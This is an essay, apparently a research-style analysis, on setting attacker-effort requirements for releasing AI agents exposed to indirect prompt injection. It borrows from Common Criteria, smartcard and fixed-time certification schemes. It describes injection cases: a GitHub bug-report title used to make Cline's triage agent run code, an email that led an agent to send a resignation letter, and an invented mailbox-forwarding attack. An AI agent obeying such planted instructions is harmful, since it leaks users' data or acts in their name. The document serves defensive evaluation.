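# How Much Attacker Effort an AI Agent Should Withstand Before Deployment

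## What an effort requirement is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example to read and send email, click through websites, or run commands on a computer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that perceives its surroundings, keeps state between turns, carries out multi-step plans, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. A stranger who fools a chatbot gets a bad answer, but one who fools an agent can get it to make a payment, delete a file, or send a message in the user's name.

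An agent has to read text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, and the model receives that text in the same form as the user's instructions. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, or injection for short. Since no current model resists every injection, a developer who wants to release an agent has to decide how much effort an attacker should need to make one succeed.

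Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, met the problem early in 2026. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline had set up an agent in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and could execute shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so an attacker could make the agent run their code by planting an instruction in a report's title. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job had access to the company's publishing credentials. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the vulnerability on January 1. Cline acted only when he made it public on February 9, and then deleted the wrong credential while replacing the exposed ones. On February 17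 someone used the credential that should have been deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed a second, harmless program. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

Someone certainly misused the credential, but how they got it is less certain. Rizwan describes the injection as a route an attacker could take, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, records that an unknown actor "reportedly" took it. Whether or not the attacker used that route, filing a bug report is free, so little besides the model's own resistance to planted instructions prevented a stranger from reaching that command line.

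### Why "no attack works" is not a usable rule

Nobody can check whether an agent meets the obvious requirement for release, that no injection works against it. To show that an agent never obeys a planted instruction, a tester would have to anticipate every text an attacker might write, and the number of possible texts is practically endless.

Developers say the same about their own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that works inside the user's browser. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent, and it found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that guarantees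 are hard to give. It aims instead to keep increasing the effort an attack takes.

This applies even when no attack succeeds in a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, let through no attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, however, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. Zero out of 129 is itself compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. The contrast was sharper for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

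### Counting attempts and successes

An attempt is one run of the agent on content that contains one injection. Success also needs a definition, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives a clear example. Google gives a test agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned private details such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private details to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so Google tries each injection on many conversations and measures the share of attempts that succeed.

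That share is an attack success rate (ASR) per attempt. The other common measure, ASR@*k*, is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once in the first *k* attempts. A scenario is one user task paired with one attacker goal.

The success rate per attempt can differ widely from ASR@10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 10 attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts on each of 100 scenarios and succeeds 20 times. The rate per attempt is 2%. ASR@10 is also 2% if the successes all fall in two scenarios, but it is 20% if each falls in a different scenario.

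Nor can a developer simply calculate one from the other. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the 17.8% that VentureBeat reported for one attempt would grow to about 95% by the fifteenth. The figure it gives for the two-hundredth is 78.6%. Attempts are evidently not independent draws: some scenarios give way at once and others hold out for a long time. A release rule has to state which rate it means, and for ASR@k it has to state the *k*.

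It also matters whether the attacker learns anything between attempts. A fixed attack suite is a set of attacks that somebody wrote in advance and that testers replay unchanged. It is cheap, and it gives a fair comparison between two versions of a product. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the target behaves. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, built one out of language models: one model writes an injection, another diagnoses why it failed, and the first rewrites it. They ran it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, chat and office tasks. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the benchmark's stock injection broke 10.4% of scenarios in one attempt. Rewriting that injection, for up to 601 attempts per scenario, broke 68.2%. The target was the same throughout. (Most of twelve published defences, the majority of which had first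 reported rates near zero, went above 90% once attackers adapted, as Damianakis and Psounis recall.)

Adaptation helped less against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model and the most robust target in the study. The same procedure raised the number of broken scenarios from 4 to 6 out of 97.

### Attacker, budget, allowed rate

"The agent is secure" is thus an unfinished sentence. To finish it, a developer has to name an attacker, a budget, and the highest success rate that the attacker may reach within the budget. A release rule with those parts is an effort requirement. For an assistant that handles email, one might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

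> The attacker is an outsider who can email the user but can't see the mailbox or the model's inner workings. With 40 hours of skilled work and 500 attempts per scenario, the attacker must not get private data sent out in more than 2% of scenarios.

Some attackers can do better than others even on the first attempt. Damianakis and Psounis also tested a rival attack model that its makers had already trained on a related benchmark and against other targets. It broke 42.6% of the Qwen scenarios on the first attempt, about four times the share that the stock injection broke. The two attacks would count as equal effort under a budget that counts only attempts, because such a budget leaves out the preparation.

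Whether a model meets an effort requirement depends on both the attempt budget and the allowed rate of successful attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for several models within 15 attempts. A 5% limit at that budget would admit Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%) but exclude Opus 4.8 (5.5%), Sonnet 5 (5.9%), Muse Spark (16.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). If the budget were one attempt, Opus 4.8 would pass at 0.5%. If the budget stayed at 15 attempts but the limit were 1%, no model in the comparison would pass. A developer who can choose the budget after seeing the results can get nearly any verdict it likes, which is a good reason to fix the rule first.

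The rule should also specify the attacker's goal. An agent that mentions a planted instruction in its summary has done much less harm than one that mails out a passport number, and a test that counts both as successes will give a higher success rate than one that counts only the second. The rule also has to apply to the product as users will get it, including its safeguards. In the graphical setting that VentureBeat described, adding safeguards around Opus 4.6 lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

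### What effort consists of

Attacker effort has several components, and money can buy most of them. The most obvious is time, the hours someone spends finding an injection that works. Another is skill, which affects how much an attacker can achieve in those hours. Finding an attack and using it can require very different amounts of skill. In one of Damianakis and Psounis's runs, the injections that broke a scenario had a median length of 31 words, short enough for anyone to copy.

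An attacker's knowledge of the target can include anything from its system prompt to its weights. Two of the three automated attacks that Google describes get a score from the target for how likely the attack is to succeed, and keep the changes that raise it. The other assumes an outsider who sees only the target's text output. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker no access to the model's internals, but they tell it the user's exact task, let it read the transcript of each failure, and report after every attempt whether it worked. They call this deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows so much about the deployment.

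Queries are the attacker's attempts, and testers like this measure because attempts are easy to count. Compute is the processing that the attacker's own models use while they search. It can be small. Damianakis and Psounis report that their method takes about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt on Qwen3.6-35B, including the target's share, so 601 attempts take about six minutes.

The last component is the opportunity to try unnoticed. Damianakis and Psounis point out that every failed attempt risks detection. For example, 500 suspicious emails to one mailbox should attract attention. A tester working on a private copy of the agent doesn't face this risk, and neither does an attacker who can buy the same product, practise on it privately, and send the victim only the attack that worked. So a limit of 500 attempts means something different for an agent that anyone can rent than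 for one that runs inside a single company.

By the 1970s, computer security had borrowed the idea of a work factor from physical security. The work factor is the effort needed to get around a protection, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible combinations. A person typing one every five seconds would need 26 days without sleep to try them all, while a machine testing a million per second would need less than half a second. The designer can therefore calculate, without attempting an attack, that the password is adequate against the person but worthless against the machine.

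The idea came with a caution even then, because many protections have no list of keys to run through. An attacker gets past them by waiting for a fault or finding a mistake in how they were built, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Finding a working injection looks much more like hunting for a mistake than guessing a password. If one team needs 40 hours to find one, that figure describes only that team's search, and the next team may need four hours.

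### Three agents, four answers

How much effort to require depends on what an attacker could gain, which varies widely between agents. Three hypothetical agents illustrate the range.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | What a successful injection gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page summariser | Public web pages | Return a summary to the user; it holds no private data | A false or slanted summary |
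| Email assistant | All of the user's incoming mail | Search the mailbox and send mail | Private messages, or mail in the user's name |
| Coding agent | Public bug reports | Run commands; it holds deployment credentials | The attacker's code inside the product and on its users' machines |

The coding agent is similar to Cline's, except that it holds its credentials directly. The email assistant is the kind of agent Google tested. The agents differ in permissions, meaning the data an agent can read and the actions it can take, and in exposure, meaning how many outsiders can put text in front of it and how many running copies read that text. A 2% success rate within 500 attempts might be a nuisance in the summariser, but it is hard to justify in the coding agent, where one success can reach everyone who installs the next release.

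Practitioners in four fields disagree about how much attacker effort a system should withstand. Product certifiers, under schemes such as the Common Criteria, score the effort an attack needs and require a product to withstand every attack below a set score. Penetration testers agree on an amount of work in advance, attack until they have used it up, and let the client decide based on what they found. Researchers in adversarial machine learning hold that a defence is unproven until it has been tested against the strongest adaptive attacker anyone can mount. System designers assume that some injection will get through, so they restrict what the agent can read and do to limit what the attacker gains.

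## Rating attacks as product certification does

In product certification, the developer states before testing what kind of attacker the product has to withstand. An independent laboratory then looks for attacks that work, and the product fails if that kind of attacker could carry out even one of them. The best-known rules of this kind are the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and payment terminals. Evaluators use the standard's methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), which shares its content with ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

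### Why choose the attacker first

An attacker who can practise on a private copy of an agent sends only the injection that worked there. If testers report that 2% of their attempts succeeded, the attacker cares about those 2% and how much effort it takes to find them. A product is therefore about as strong as the easiest attack that works against it, and certifiers try to establish how much effort that attack takes.

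These ratings also count effort that a budget of attempts leaves out, such as the time and skill that went into the pre-trained attack model in Damianakis and Psounis's study.

Fixing the attacker's budget before the evaluation also prevents the developer from choosing one to suit the results. The developer states the level of resistance it claims in a document called the security target, and the laboratory evaluates the product against that claim.

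Finally, a rule that fails an agent if even one low-effort attack succeeds suits the coding agent, where a single successful attack is a disaster, better than it suits the page summariser.

### From five factors to a verdict

Evaluators first list the attack scenarios that matter for the product in the place where people will use it. They score each scenario on five factors, and run the attack when they can't tell from analysis alone whether it works.

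Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill. A layman has none, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Knowledge of the product means information specific to that product, which may be restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement), sensitive (kept within particular teams) or critical (seen by only a few individuals). Window of opportunity covers the access the attack requires, including the risk of being noticed and the number of copies the attacker has to obtain. Equipment ranges from a computer with downloaded tools to specially built machines.

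Common Criteria evaluators use these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two, three, four, five or six months 7, 10, 13, 15 or 17 respectively; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack cannot be carried out |
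| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The sum is the attack potential that the attack requires:

S = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

Each sum falls in a band, and the band determines which level of AVA_VAN the product can still hold if the attack works. AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria label for vulnerability analysis, and its levels run from 1 to 5.

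| Score of a working attack | Band | Highest level the product can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The verdict therefore depends on the lowest-scoring attack that works. For the product to pass, that attack must score at least 10 points at levels 1 and 2, 14 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 25 at level 5. If a developer claims level 5 and the evaluators break the product with a 21-point attack, the product fails, although it could have passed at level 4.

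To choose a level, the developer scores every attack that must not succeed and claims a level that covers the highest score. The developer also considers the attacker's motivation at this stage, because a valuable target attracts people who will spend more, but motivation adds no points of its own.

The level also determines how thoroughly the evaluators look for weaknesses. At level 1 they search public sources for known ones. At level 2 they add an unstructured analysis of their own, at level 3 they concentrate on parts of the design that worry them, and at levels 4 and 5 they follow a plan that covers all the design evidence. The public search has to include conference papers and theses only from level 3 upwards. For prompt injection, this would be an odd gap at levels 1 and 2, because researchers describe many attacks in papers.

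Evaluators also record residual vulnerabilities, which are attacks that work but take more effort than the chosen attacker can manage. FMV, the Swedish certification body, only requires evaluators to report those in the next band up, because they typically won't recognise the harder ones. A level 2 report would mention a known Enhanced-Basic attack but could omit a Moderate one.

One of the methodology's own examples shows how evaluators deal with an attack that depends on luck. Users of a terminal pick a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. Four-digit numbers allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 choices, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. Because the terminal locks after repeated failures, an attacker can make at most 60 guesses an hour, so the average search takes 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment can do that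 within a week. Common Criteria gives this attack 1 point and calls it "not rated", below Basic. (Going by the tables, the score should probably be 2, since easy access earns a point as well, and Basic starts at 0. The product fails either way.)

The points are based on judgement, and the methodology includes a warning that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. For example, the scale treats an expert as equivalent to a little under two months of work, but nobody has shown that this is exactly right.

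### Scoring an injection against the email assistant

The following example is an illustration. The attack and its ratings are invented.

An attacker who specialises in language models wants the email assistant to forward a user's private messages. She subscribes to the same assistant, fills a mailbox with made-up mail, and works for three weeks until she has a message that succeeds reliably. Then she sends it to the victim.

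Three weeks falls under "up to a month", which scores 4 points. Devising a new attack takes an expert, which scores 6. She used only public information, which scores 0. Opportunity also scores 0, because practising on her own copy carried no risk of detection and anyone can email the victim. Equipment scores 0 because she needed only a laptop and a subscription. The total is 10, or Enhanced-Basic. If the evaluators found no attack with a lower score, the assistant could hold level 2.

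Now suppose she publishes the message with instructions. Someone with no expertise can copy it and send it the same afternoon. The scores for time and expertise both drop to 0, which brings the total to 0.

| Factor | Found from scratch | Working script is public |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
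| Total | 10 (Enhanced-Basic) | 0 (Basic) |

Most of the drop in points comes from expertise, but losing either set of points alone would have put the attack in the lowest band. The assistant now fails at every level, even though it has not been changed.

Changing a single judgement would also reverse the first verdict. If a second laboratory rated the attacker proficient instead of expert, the total would be 7 points and the assistant would fail immediately. Because such judgements are open to dispute, the laboratory in a European smartcard evaluation has to justify each value. The developer can contest it, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

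An injection's success rate affects the score only indirectly. If a message works one time in 50, an attacker targeting one user might have to send dozens, and the user may notice. An evaluator could stretch the rule's wording to count each message as a sample of the product, and so rate the opportunity as moderate. That would add 4 points, raising the score from 10 to 14 and the attack's rating to Moderate. But an attacker who doesn't care whose mail she gets can send one message to each of 50 users, and her score stays at 10. The assistant would therefore be rated as more resistant to a targeted attack than to a mass mailing, which is probably right.

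If attackers need only public information and ordinary equipment and can practice easily, only time and expertise score points, so one can translate the levels into working time. The table gives the time that every successful injection would have to take for each level.

| Level | If an expert can find it | If a proficient person can find it |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | More than two weeks | More than one month |
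| AVA_VAN.3 | More than two months | More than three months |
| AVA_VAN.4 | More than four months | More than five months |
| AVA_VAN.5 | More than six months | No length of time is enough |

These requirements are demanding. The hypothetical release rule for the email assistant in the previous section gave the attacker 40 hours of skilled work. An injection that takes an expert one week scores 7, so withstanding 40 hours would not earn even the lowest level. The method also does not allow for a small rate of successful attacks. If an expert could have prepared any one of Gray Swan's successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 within two weeks, using nothing harder to obtain than a subscription, an agent built on that model would fail at every level.

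A developer can also describe the attacker directly. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses five classes of attacker that differ in staffing, time and budget. Such a class is easier to picture than a score of 14, and it includes money, which affects the Common Criteria score only through what it buys. But an evaluator can't tell from the class alone whether a given attack is within its reach. Somebody still has to estimate how much effort the attack takes, and the point table is a method for doing that. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because a developer can use the classes to decide which attackers to worry about, and evaluators can use the scores as a common way to argue about individual attacks.

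### Why smartcard evaluators keep two scores

In the general methodology, a single score covers both finding an attack and carrying it out. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately, following *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes for the European version of the scheme. They score identification, which is creating the attack and demonstrating it once, and exploitation, which is repeating it on another card with a script from the identification phase. They assume that a different person repeats the attack, then add the two scores.

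They do this because a card issuer has to plan for what happens after someone publishes an attack script online. An attack that took a month to find may still need a laboratory for each stolen card, or it may take a few minutes at home. A single total can't distinguish these cases. ENISA acknowledges that assuming a shared script is pessimistic, since rival criminal groups have little reason to help one another.

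The invented injection can be scored with the smartcard table, alongside an invented attack on a card. In the card attack, an expert with restricted documentation and about 20 cards spends three weeks finding the right spot to hit with a laser. A proficient person with a similar laser can then repeat the attack in an afternoon.

| Factor | Injection: identification | Injection: exploitation | Laser: identification | Laser: exploitation |
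|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 9 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

The laser attack totals 23, which is Enhanced-Basic under the smartcard bands, where 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate and 31 or more High. The injection totals 11, and anything below 16 gets no rating. The difference in the exploitation columns is more important. The next attacker on the card, even with the script, still needs 9 points, mostly for the laser and the time to use it, while the next attacker on the assistant needs only the 2 points assigned for having a computer.

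Under the smartcard table, every easily copied injection rates as weak, however much work went into finding it in the first phase. An injection that needs only public information and a computer, and that a layman can send within the hour, scores at most 16, the lowest Basic score, even if experts in several fields spent more than four months finding it.

The smartcard rules include a similar case. If an attacker extracts a master key that all cards share, ENISA awards no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key. An injection that works on every copy of an assistant is much like a master key. Users' mailboxes and settings differ, so an injection that works on one copy may fail on others, but the attacker can find that out with little effort.

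Points for identification can also expire. The work of inventing a new type of attack counts towards its score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the technique as established and score only what it takes to apply it to the product they are evaluating. This stops a developer from claiming credit for a difficulty that attackers no longer face.

Smartcard evaluators also have a way to score attacks that relied on help a real attacker would not normally have. To save time, they may use special cards with some protections switched off, or with secrets that they chose themselves. They then score the attack twice, once as they estimate it would go without the special cards and once as they actually did it. The second score includes up to 9 extra points, depending on how closely the developer guards those cards. In most cases the lower total counts, but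 if the attack would be impractical without the special cards, and the developer keeps both the cards and the function they expose out of attackers' hands, the evaluators can treat it as impractical. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attacker comparable help when they told it the user's exact task. Scoring that attack twice would show how much of the result depended on the help.

### Where text differs from chips

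In the smartcard table, equipment can contribute as many as 15 points over the two phases, and access to samples another 9. ENISA's guide price for specialised equipment is €10,000 to €200,000, and anything more expensive is bespoke. If a manufacturer makes *n* cards of a type, identifying an attack counts as impractical if it uses up the smaller of 2,000 cards and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²). For a run of 20,000 cards, that limit is 1,025.

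Someone attacking the email assistant faces neither obstacle. A failed attempt doesn't destroy the assistant, and she can open another account if the provider closes the first. Her most expensive tool might be a graphics card, and ENISA lists even a high-end one as standard equipment.

Needing knowledge of the product can still raise an attack's score. If an injection works only for someone who has read closely guarded model weights, the general table adds 11 points, which would take the invented attack from 10 to 21. But this helps the developer only until someone finds an attack that works without the weights, because the lowest-scoring attack determines the verdict. If the agent is built on an open model, needing the weights adds no points.

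That leaves time and expertise, and automation can reduce the time. The general table gives 0 points to anything that takes up to a day, and Damianakis and Psounis needed six minutes of processor time for a full search. Building the search program took longer, but under a rule like ENISA's that work would stop counting once the technique was established. The remaining points would depend on how much skill a person still needs to use the program, and that may fall too.

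The evaluators' own limits matter more with text than with chips. ENISA expects testing a new chip at level 5 to take about three person-months, and evaluators seldom attack one product for longer. They can still give an attack the points for taking more than four months if they extrapolate from measurements, rather than from intuition or a chance success. For example, if a chip leaks a little of its key with every operation, an evaluator can measure the leak and estimate how many operations an attacker must record, without recording them all.

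It is unclear what an evaluator would measure in the search for an injection. A month of failed attempts might mean that the easiest working attack is far off, or that the next attempt will find it. The evaluator can score the attacks she has found with some confidence, but the certificate depends on her claim that no easier one exists, for which she has much less basis.

Evaluators of conventional products can partly make up for this by studying the design. At the higher levels, they examine the specification, security architecture and source code for ways an attacker might get around the protection. They can study the program around a language model in the same way, checking which tools the agent can call and which credentials it holds. But no developer can give them a comparable explanation of why the model follows one planted instruction and ignores another.

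### Could agents have their own table?

A certifier could reasonably answer some of these objections by noting that groups of specialists have already adapted the general table for products it didn't fit. They would presumably do the same for agents.

The changes are substantial. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers products whose electronics are enclosed in a protective case, such as payment terminals. An expert's contribution to finding an attack is worth 6 points in the general table, 5 for smartcards and 2 for security boxes. Smartcard evaluators count how many samples the attacker needs, while security box evaluators ask whether the samples work. If a computer runs unattended, security box evaluators divide the hours by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person works eight. A search for injections that ran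 unattended for 60 hours would count as 20 hours of work.

These rules have legal force in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists the current versions of both among the documents that apply to certification at levels 4 and 5. ND iTC (2025), a group of network device specialists, maintains its own supplement to the general methodology and updated it in November 2025. Even the European standard for evaluations of fixed length, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022), has its own method for calculating attack potential.

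Smartcard specialists from chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies also keep a shared list of known attacks, ranging from physical tampering to software attacks. A laboratory has to consider every attack on the list but needn't carry out each one, and ENISA encourages it to look for new ones. The published list gives only outlines. Certification bodies hold the details and can supply scored examples for laboratories to compare their own scores against.

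Agent developers could borrow most of this. A table for agents could drop equipment almost entirely and replace samples with the number of messages an attacker can get to the live target before someone reacts. It could also use finer time steps, because a general table that gives 0 points to everything up to a day can't separate an injection that took six minutes from one that took six hours. A shared list of attack types, with working details withheld from the public, would make it harder for a developer to pass by testing only attacks its model already resists.

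This answers the complaint that the points are wrong for text, but not the one about publication. Even if a specialist group decides that an expert is worth 9 points instead of 6, a copied message is still easy to send. The group could lower the bands until agents began to pass, but a "Moderate" rating would then indicate much weaker resistance in an agent than in a smartcard, and buyers could reasonably feel misled.

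So a score for an injection is best read as the effort needed to be the first to make it work. A developer can use the score to judge which attackers could break the agent before anyone has published a method, and two laboratories can use it to identify where they disagree. It doesn't measure the risk after publication, when anyone can repeat the attack with almost no effort. To judge that risk, the developer can look at the agent's surroundings, as certifiers do for other products. Under ENISA's rules, an attack on a security box isn't complete until the attacker gains access to something the box protects. Evaluators under the Common Criteria may also call an attack infeasible if something outside the product prevents it. Similarly, if the email assistant cannot send mail to a new address without the user's approval, an injection that works on the model still has to get past the user.

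## Testing up to an agreed limit

Evaluators who score attacks by effort have to decide how long to search for an easier attack, and the point table has no rule for when to stop. In a penetration test, a system's owner hires specialists to attack it, and the two sides agree beforehand on an amount of work, usually in person-days. The testers stop when they have done that much. Ten person-days could be one tester working for ten days or two working for five.

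A developer can budget and schedule 25 days of testing, which it can't do with testing that runs "until we are satisfied". Fixed effort also makes results easier to compare, provided the testers are equally good. If testers find three faults in one email assistant after five days and six in another after fifty, the second may well be safer, but nobody can tell from the counts.

Agreeing on the limit first also prevents the developer from ending the test early because the first week turned up nothing, and the testers from continuing until they find something to justify their fee. A time limit is especially useful for testing agents because the tester only has to report what she tried and what happened, rather than estimate how long the easiest injection would take to find.

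### What a clean report means

Suppose two specialists spend 25 person-days attacking the email assistant and never get a private message out. They can report only that two people with their skills and access found no way to do it in that version in that time. A way may still exist, and a third specialist might have found it sooner. If they spent the whole time on incoming mail, their test also doesn't cover instructions planted in calendar invitations. A client should therefore read the scope of the test before the findings.

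Another team can only partly repeat such a test. It can spend the same number of days testing the same version by the same method, but it will have different ideas and may find different faults.

An ordinary penetration test also has no pass mark. The client reads the findings and decides whether to release the system. Certification bodies that use time limits have had to add a pass mark.

### Certificates with a time limit

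France began offering a certificate of this kind, called CSPN (first-level security certification), in 2008, at first as an experiment. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets out the procedure in *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023). A licensed laboratory normally gets 25 person-days, to be used within eight calendar weeks. It gets another 10 if the product's main protections rely on cryptography. ANSSI can change the total, and the laboratory can propose a change, for instance because the product is hard to install or has many security functions, but the total must stay between 15 and 60 person-days. ANSSI says it limits the work to control cost and delay.

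During those weeks the laboratory works in what ANSSI calls "tunnel mode". The company that ordered the evaluation may not contact the evaluators unless they ask, and it sees no results until ANSSI has approved them. It also cannot update the product without ANSSI's consent. These rules stop a developer from patching each flaw as the evaluators find it and then presenting the last version as the one that survived 25 days.

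Germany's agency, BSI, introduced a compatible scheme, BSZ, in 2021. According to ANSSI and BSI's *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022), the laboratory and the certification body agree on a budget before work starts, again between 15 and 60 person-days. The developer's main document is a product description of about ten pages. The two agencies have recognised most of each other's certificates since 2022. BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* lists fairly conventional products, such as network components and internet-connected devices. BSI's *Documents for BSZ* includes a separate guideline for working out the effort.

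Both schemes are based on the European standard EN 17640. CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 'Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products'* (2022) explains that "fixed time" means a time frame set before the evaluation begins. In the iTeh Standards edition, the standard leaves the number of days to whoever sets up a scheme, who chooses it after assessing the risks in the scheme's field and deciding how strong an attacker to assume. Penetration testing is compulsory only at the highest of three assurance levels, and at the lowest a developer may assess its own product. A buyer who sees "fixed-time evaluation" on a label therefore needs to ask which level was used and how many days the evaluation lasted.

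CSPN meets the standard's requirements for the highest level. Under ANSSI's *Critères pour l’évaluation en vue d’une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024), CSPN evaluators score each working attack with almost the same point table as the Common Criteria. The product fails if any attack scores 13 or less, the same threshold as AVA_VAN.3. The certificate therefore depends on both a limit on attacker effort, measured in points, and a limit on the evaluator's time, measured in days.

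The invented injection scored 10, so the email assistant would fail. To pass, it would have to withstand more than two months of attacks by an expert with no inside knowledge. Two months contain about 43 working days, but the evaluators have 25, and they spend some of those checking that the product's security functions work as the developer describes. Finding no successful attack in that time is evidence that the assistant meets the pass mark only if the evaluators find attacks at least 1.7 times as fast as that expert would.

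ANSSI's instructions on how to spend the days help a little. Evaluators should try the easiest attacks first, which means even a short test covers the attacks that the largest number of people could carry out. They should also justify their priorities and change the plan as they learn. For example, if they find strong barriers between parts of the product, they can postpone attacks that would have to cross them. If they manage to run code in a process with few privileges, they may drop another test to see how far they can get from there.

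Evaluators may also fail a product if it has more known vulnerabilities than they can analyse in the time available. The developer can argue that each one is fixed or irrelevant, but the evaluators have to check the argument themselves. A similar rule would suit agents. Researchers have described many ways to plant instructions, and a developer seeking a certificate would have to show how its agent handles them.

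When a product passes, ANSSI claims only that nobody managed to exploit a vulnerability at Enhanced-Basic level during the evaluation. It says no one can guarantee that the product has no exploitable vulnerability. The certificate covers a single version for three years. If someone finds a vulnerability in that time, ANSSI can suspend the certificate, and the developer then has a month to propose a remedy and up to three more months to carry it out.

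### Why an agent would struggle to get one

An agent's resistance to injection probably couldn't earn a CSPN certificate under the 2023 procedure. ANSSI rejects technologies that have no established body of knowledge to test against. It also accepts only certain security functions, such as encrypted communication, access control, data protection and logging. It excludes functions that analyse or detect, such as application firewalls, file filters and intrusion detection, and treats them only as extra places to attack. A filter that scans the user's mail for planted instructions is a detection function, so it would be excluded. The model's tendency to ignore such instructions is not an accepted function either.

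Testing up to an agreed limit is more likely to work for the program around the model than for the model itself. For example, restricting the email assistant to addresses that the user has approved is a form of access control, which evaluators already know how to test.

Timing is another difficulty. Developers publish a system card, a long document on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, 57 days later. A laboratory that began evaluating an agent on the day Opus 4.8 came out would have used up its eight weeks the day before Opus 5 replaced it. ANSSI has a cheaper procedure for extending a certificate to a new version. But a new model can change how an agent responds to every injection the evaluators tried, so it is hard to see which results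 they could safely reuse.

### Banks set a minimum instead

EU financial regulators set a minimum test length, whereas CSPN and BSZ set a maximum. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important banks and other financial firms for threat-led penetration tests. Researchers first study which criminal or state groups are likely to target the firm. Testers then imitate those groups on the firm's live systems, with only a few staff aware of the exercise. DORA's detailed rules and TIBER-EU, the framework European central banks use for such tests, both require at least 12 weeks of active attack.

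Twelve weeks is one and a half times as long as CSPN allows, although the two limits measure different things. The bank rule sets the calendar time but not the number of testers. Calendar time matters here because the testers have to avoid detection, and 500 suspicious emails are less conspicuous over three months than in one afternoon. Testers would also need to spread out their attacks on the email assistant in its normal surroundings, with the provider's monitoring switched on, but not on a private copy in a laboratory.

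If the testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a login that a real attacker might have obtained with more time. The test can then continue to the systems behind the login, so the bank learns how well those would resist an attack. The test has no pass mark, but the bank has to draw up a plan to fix what the testers found.

### Attempts in place of days

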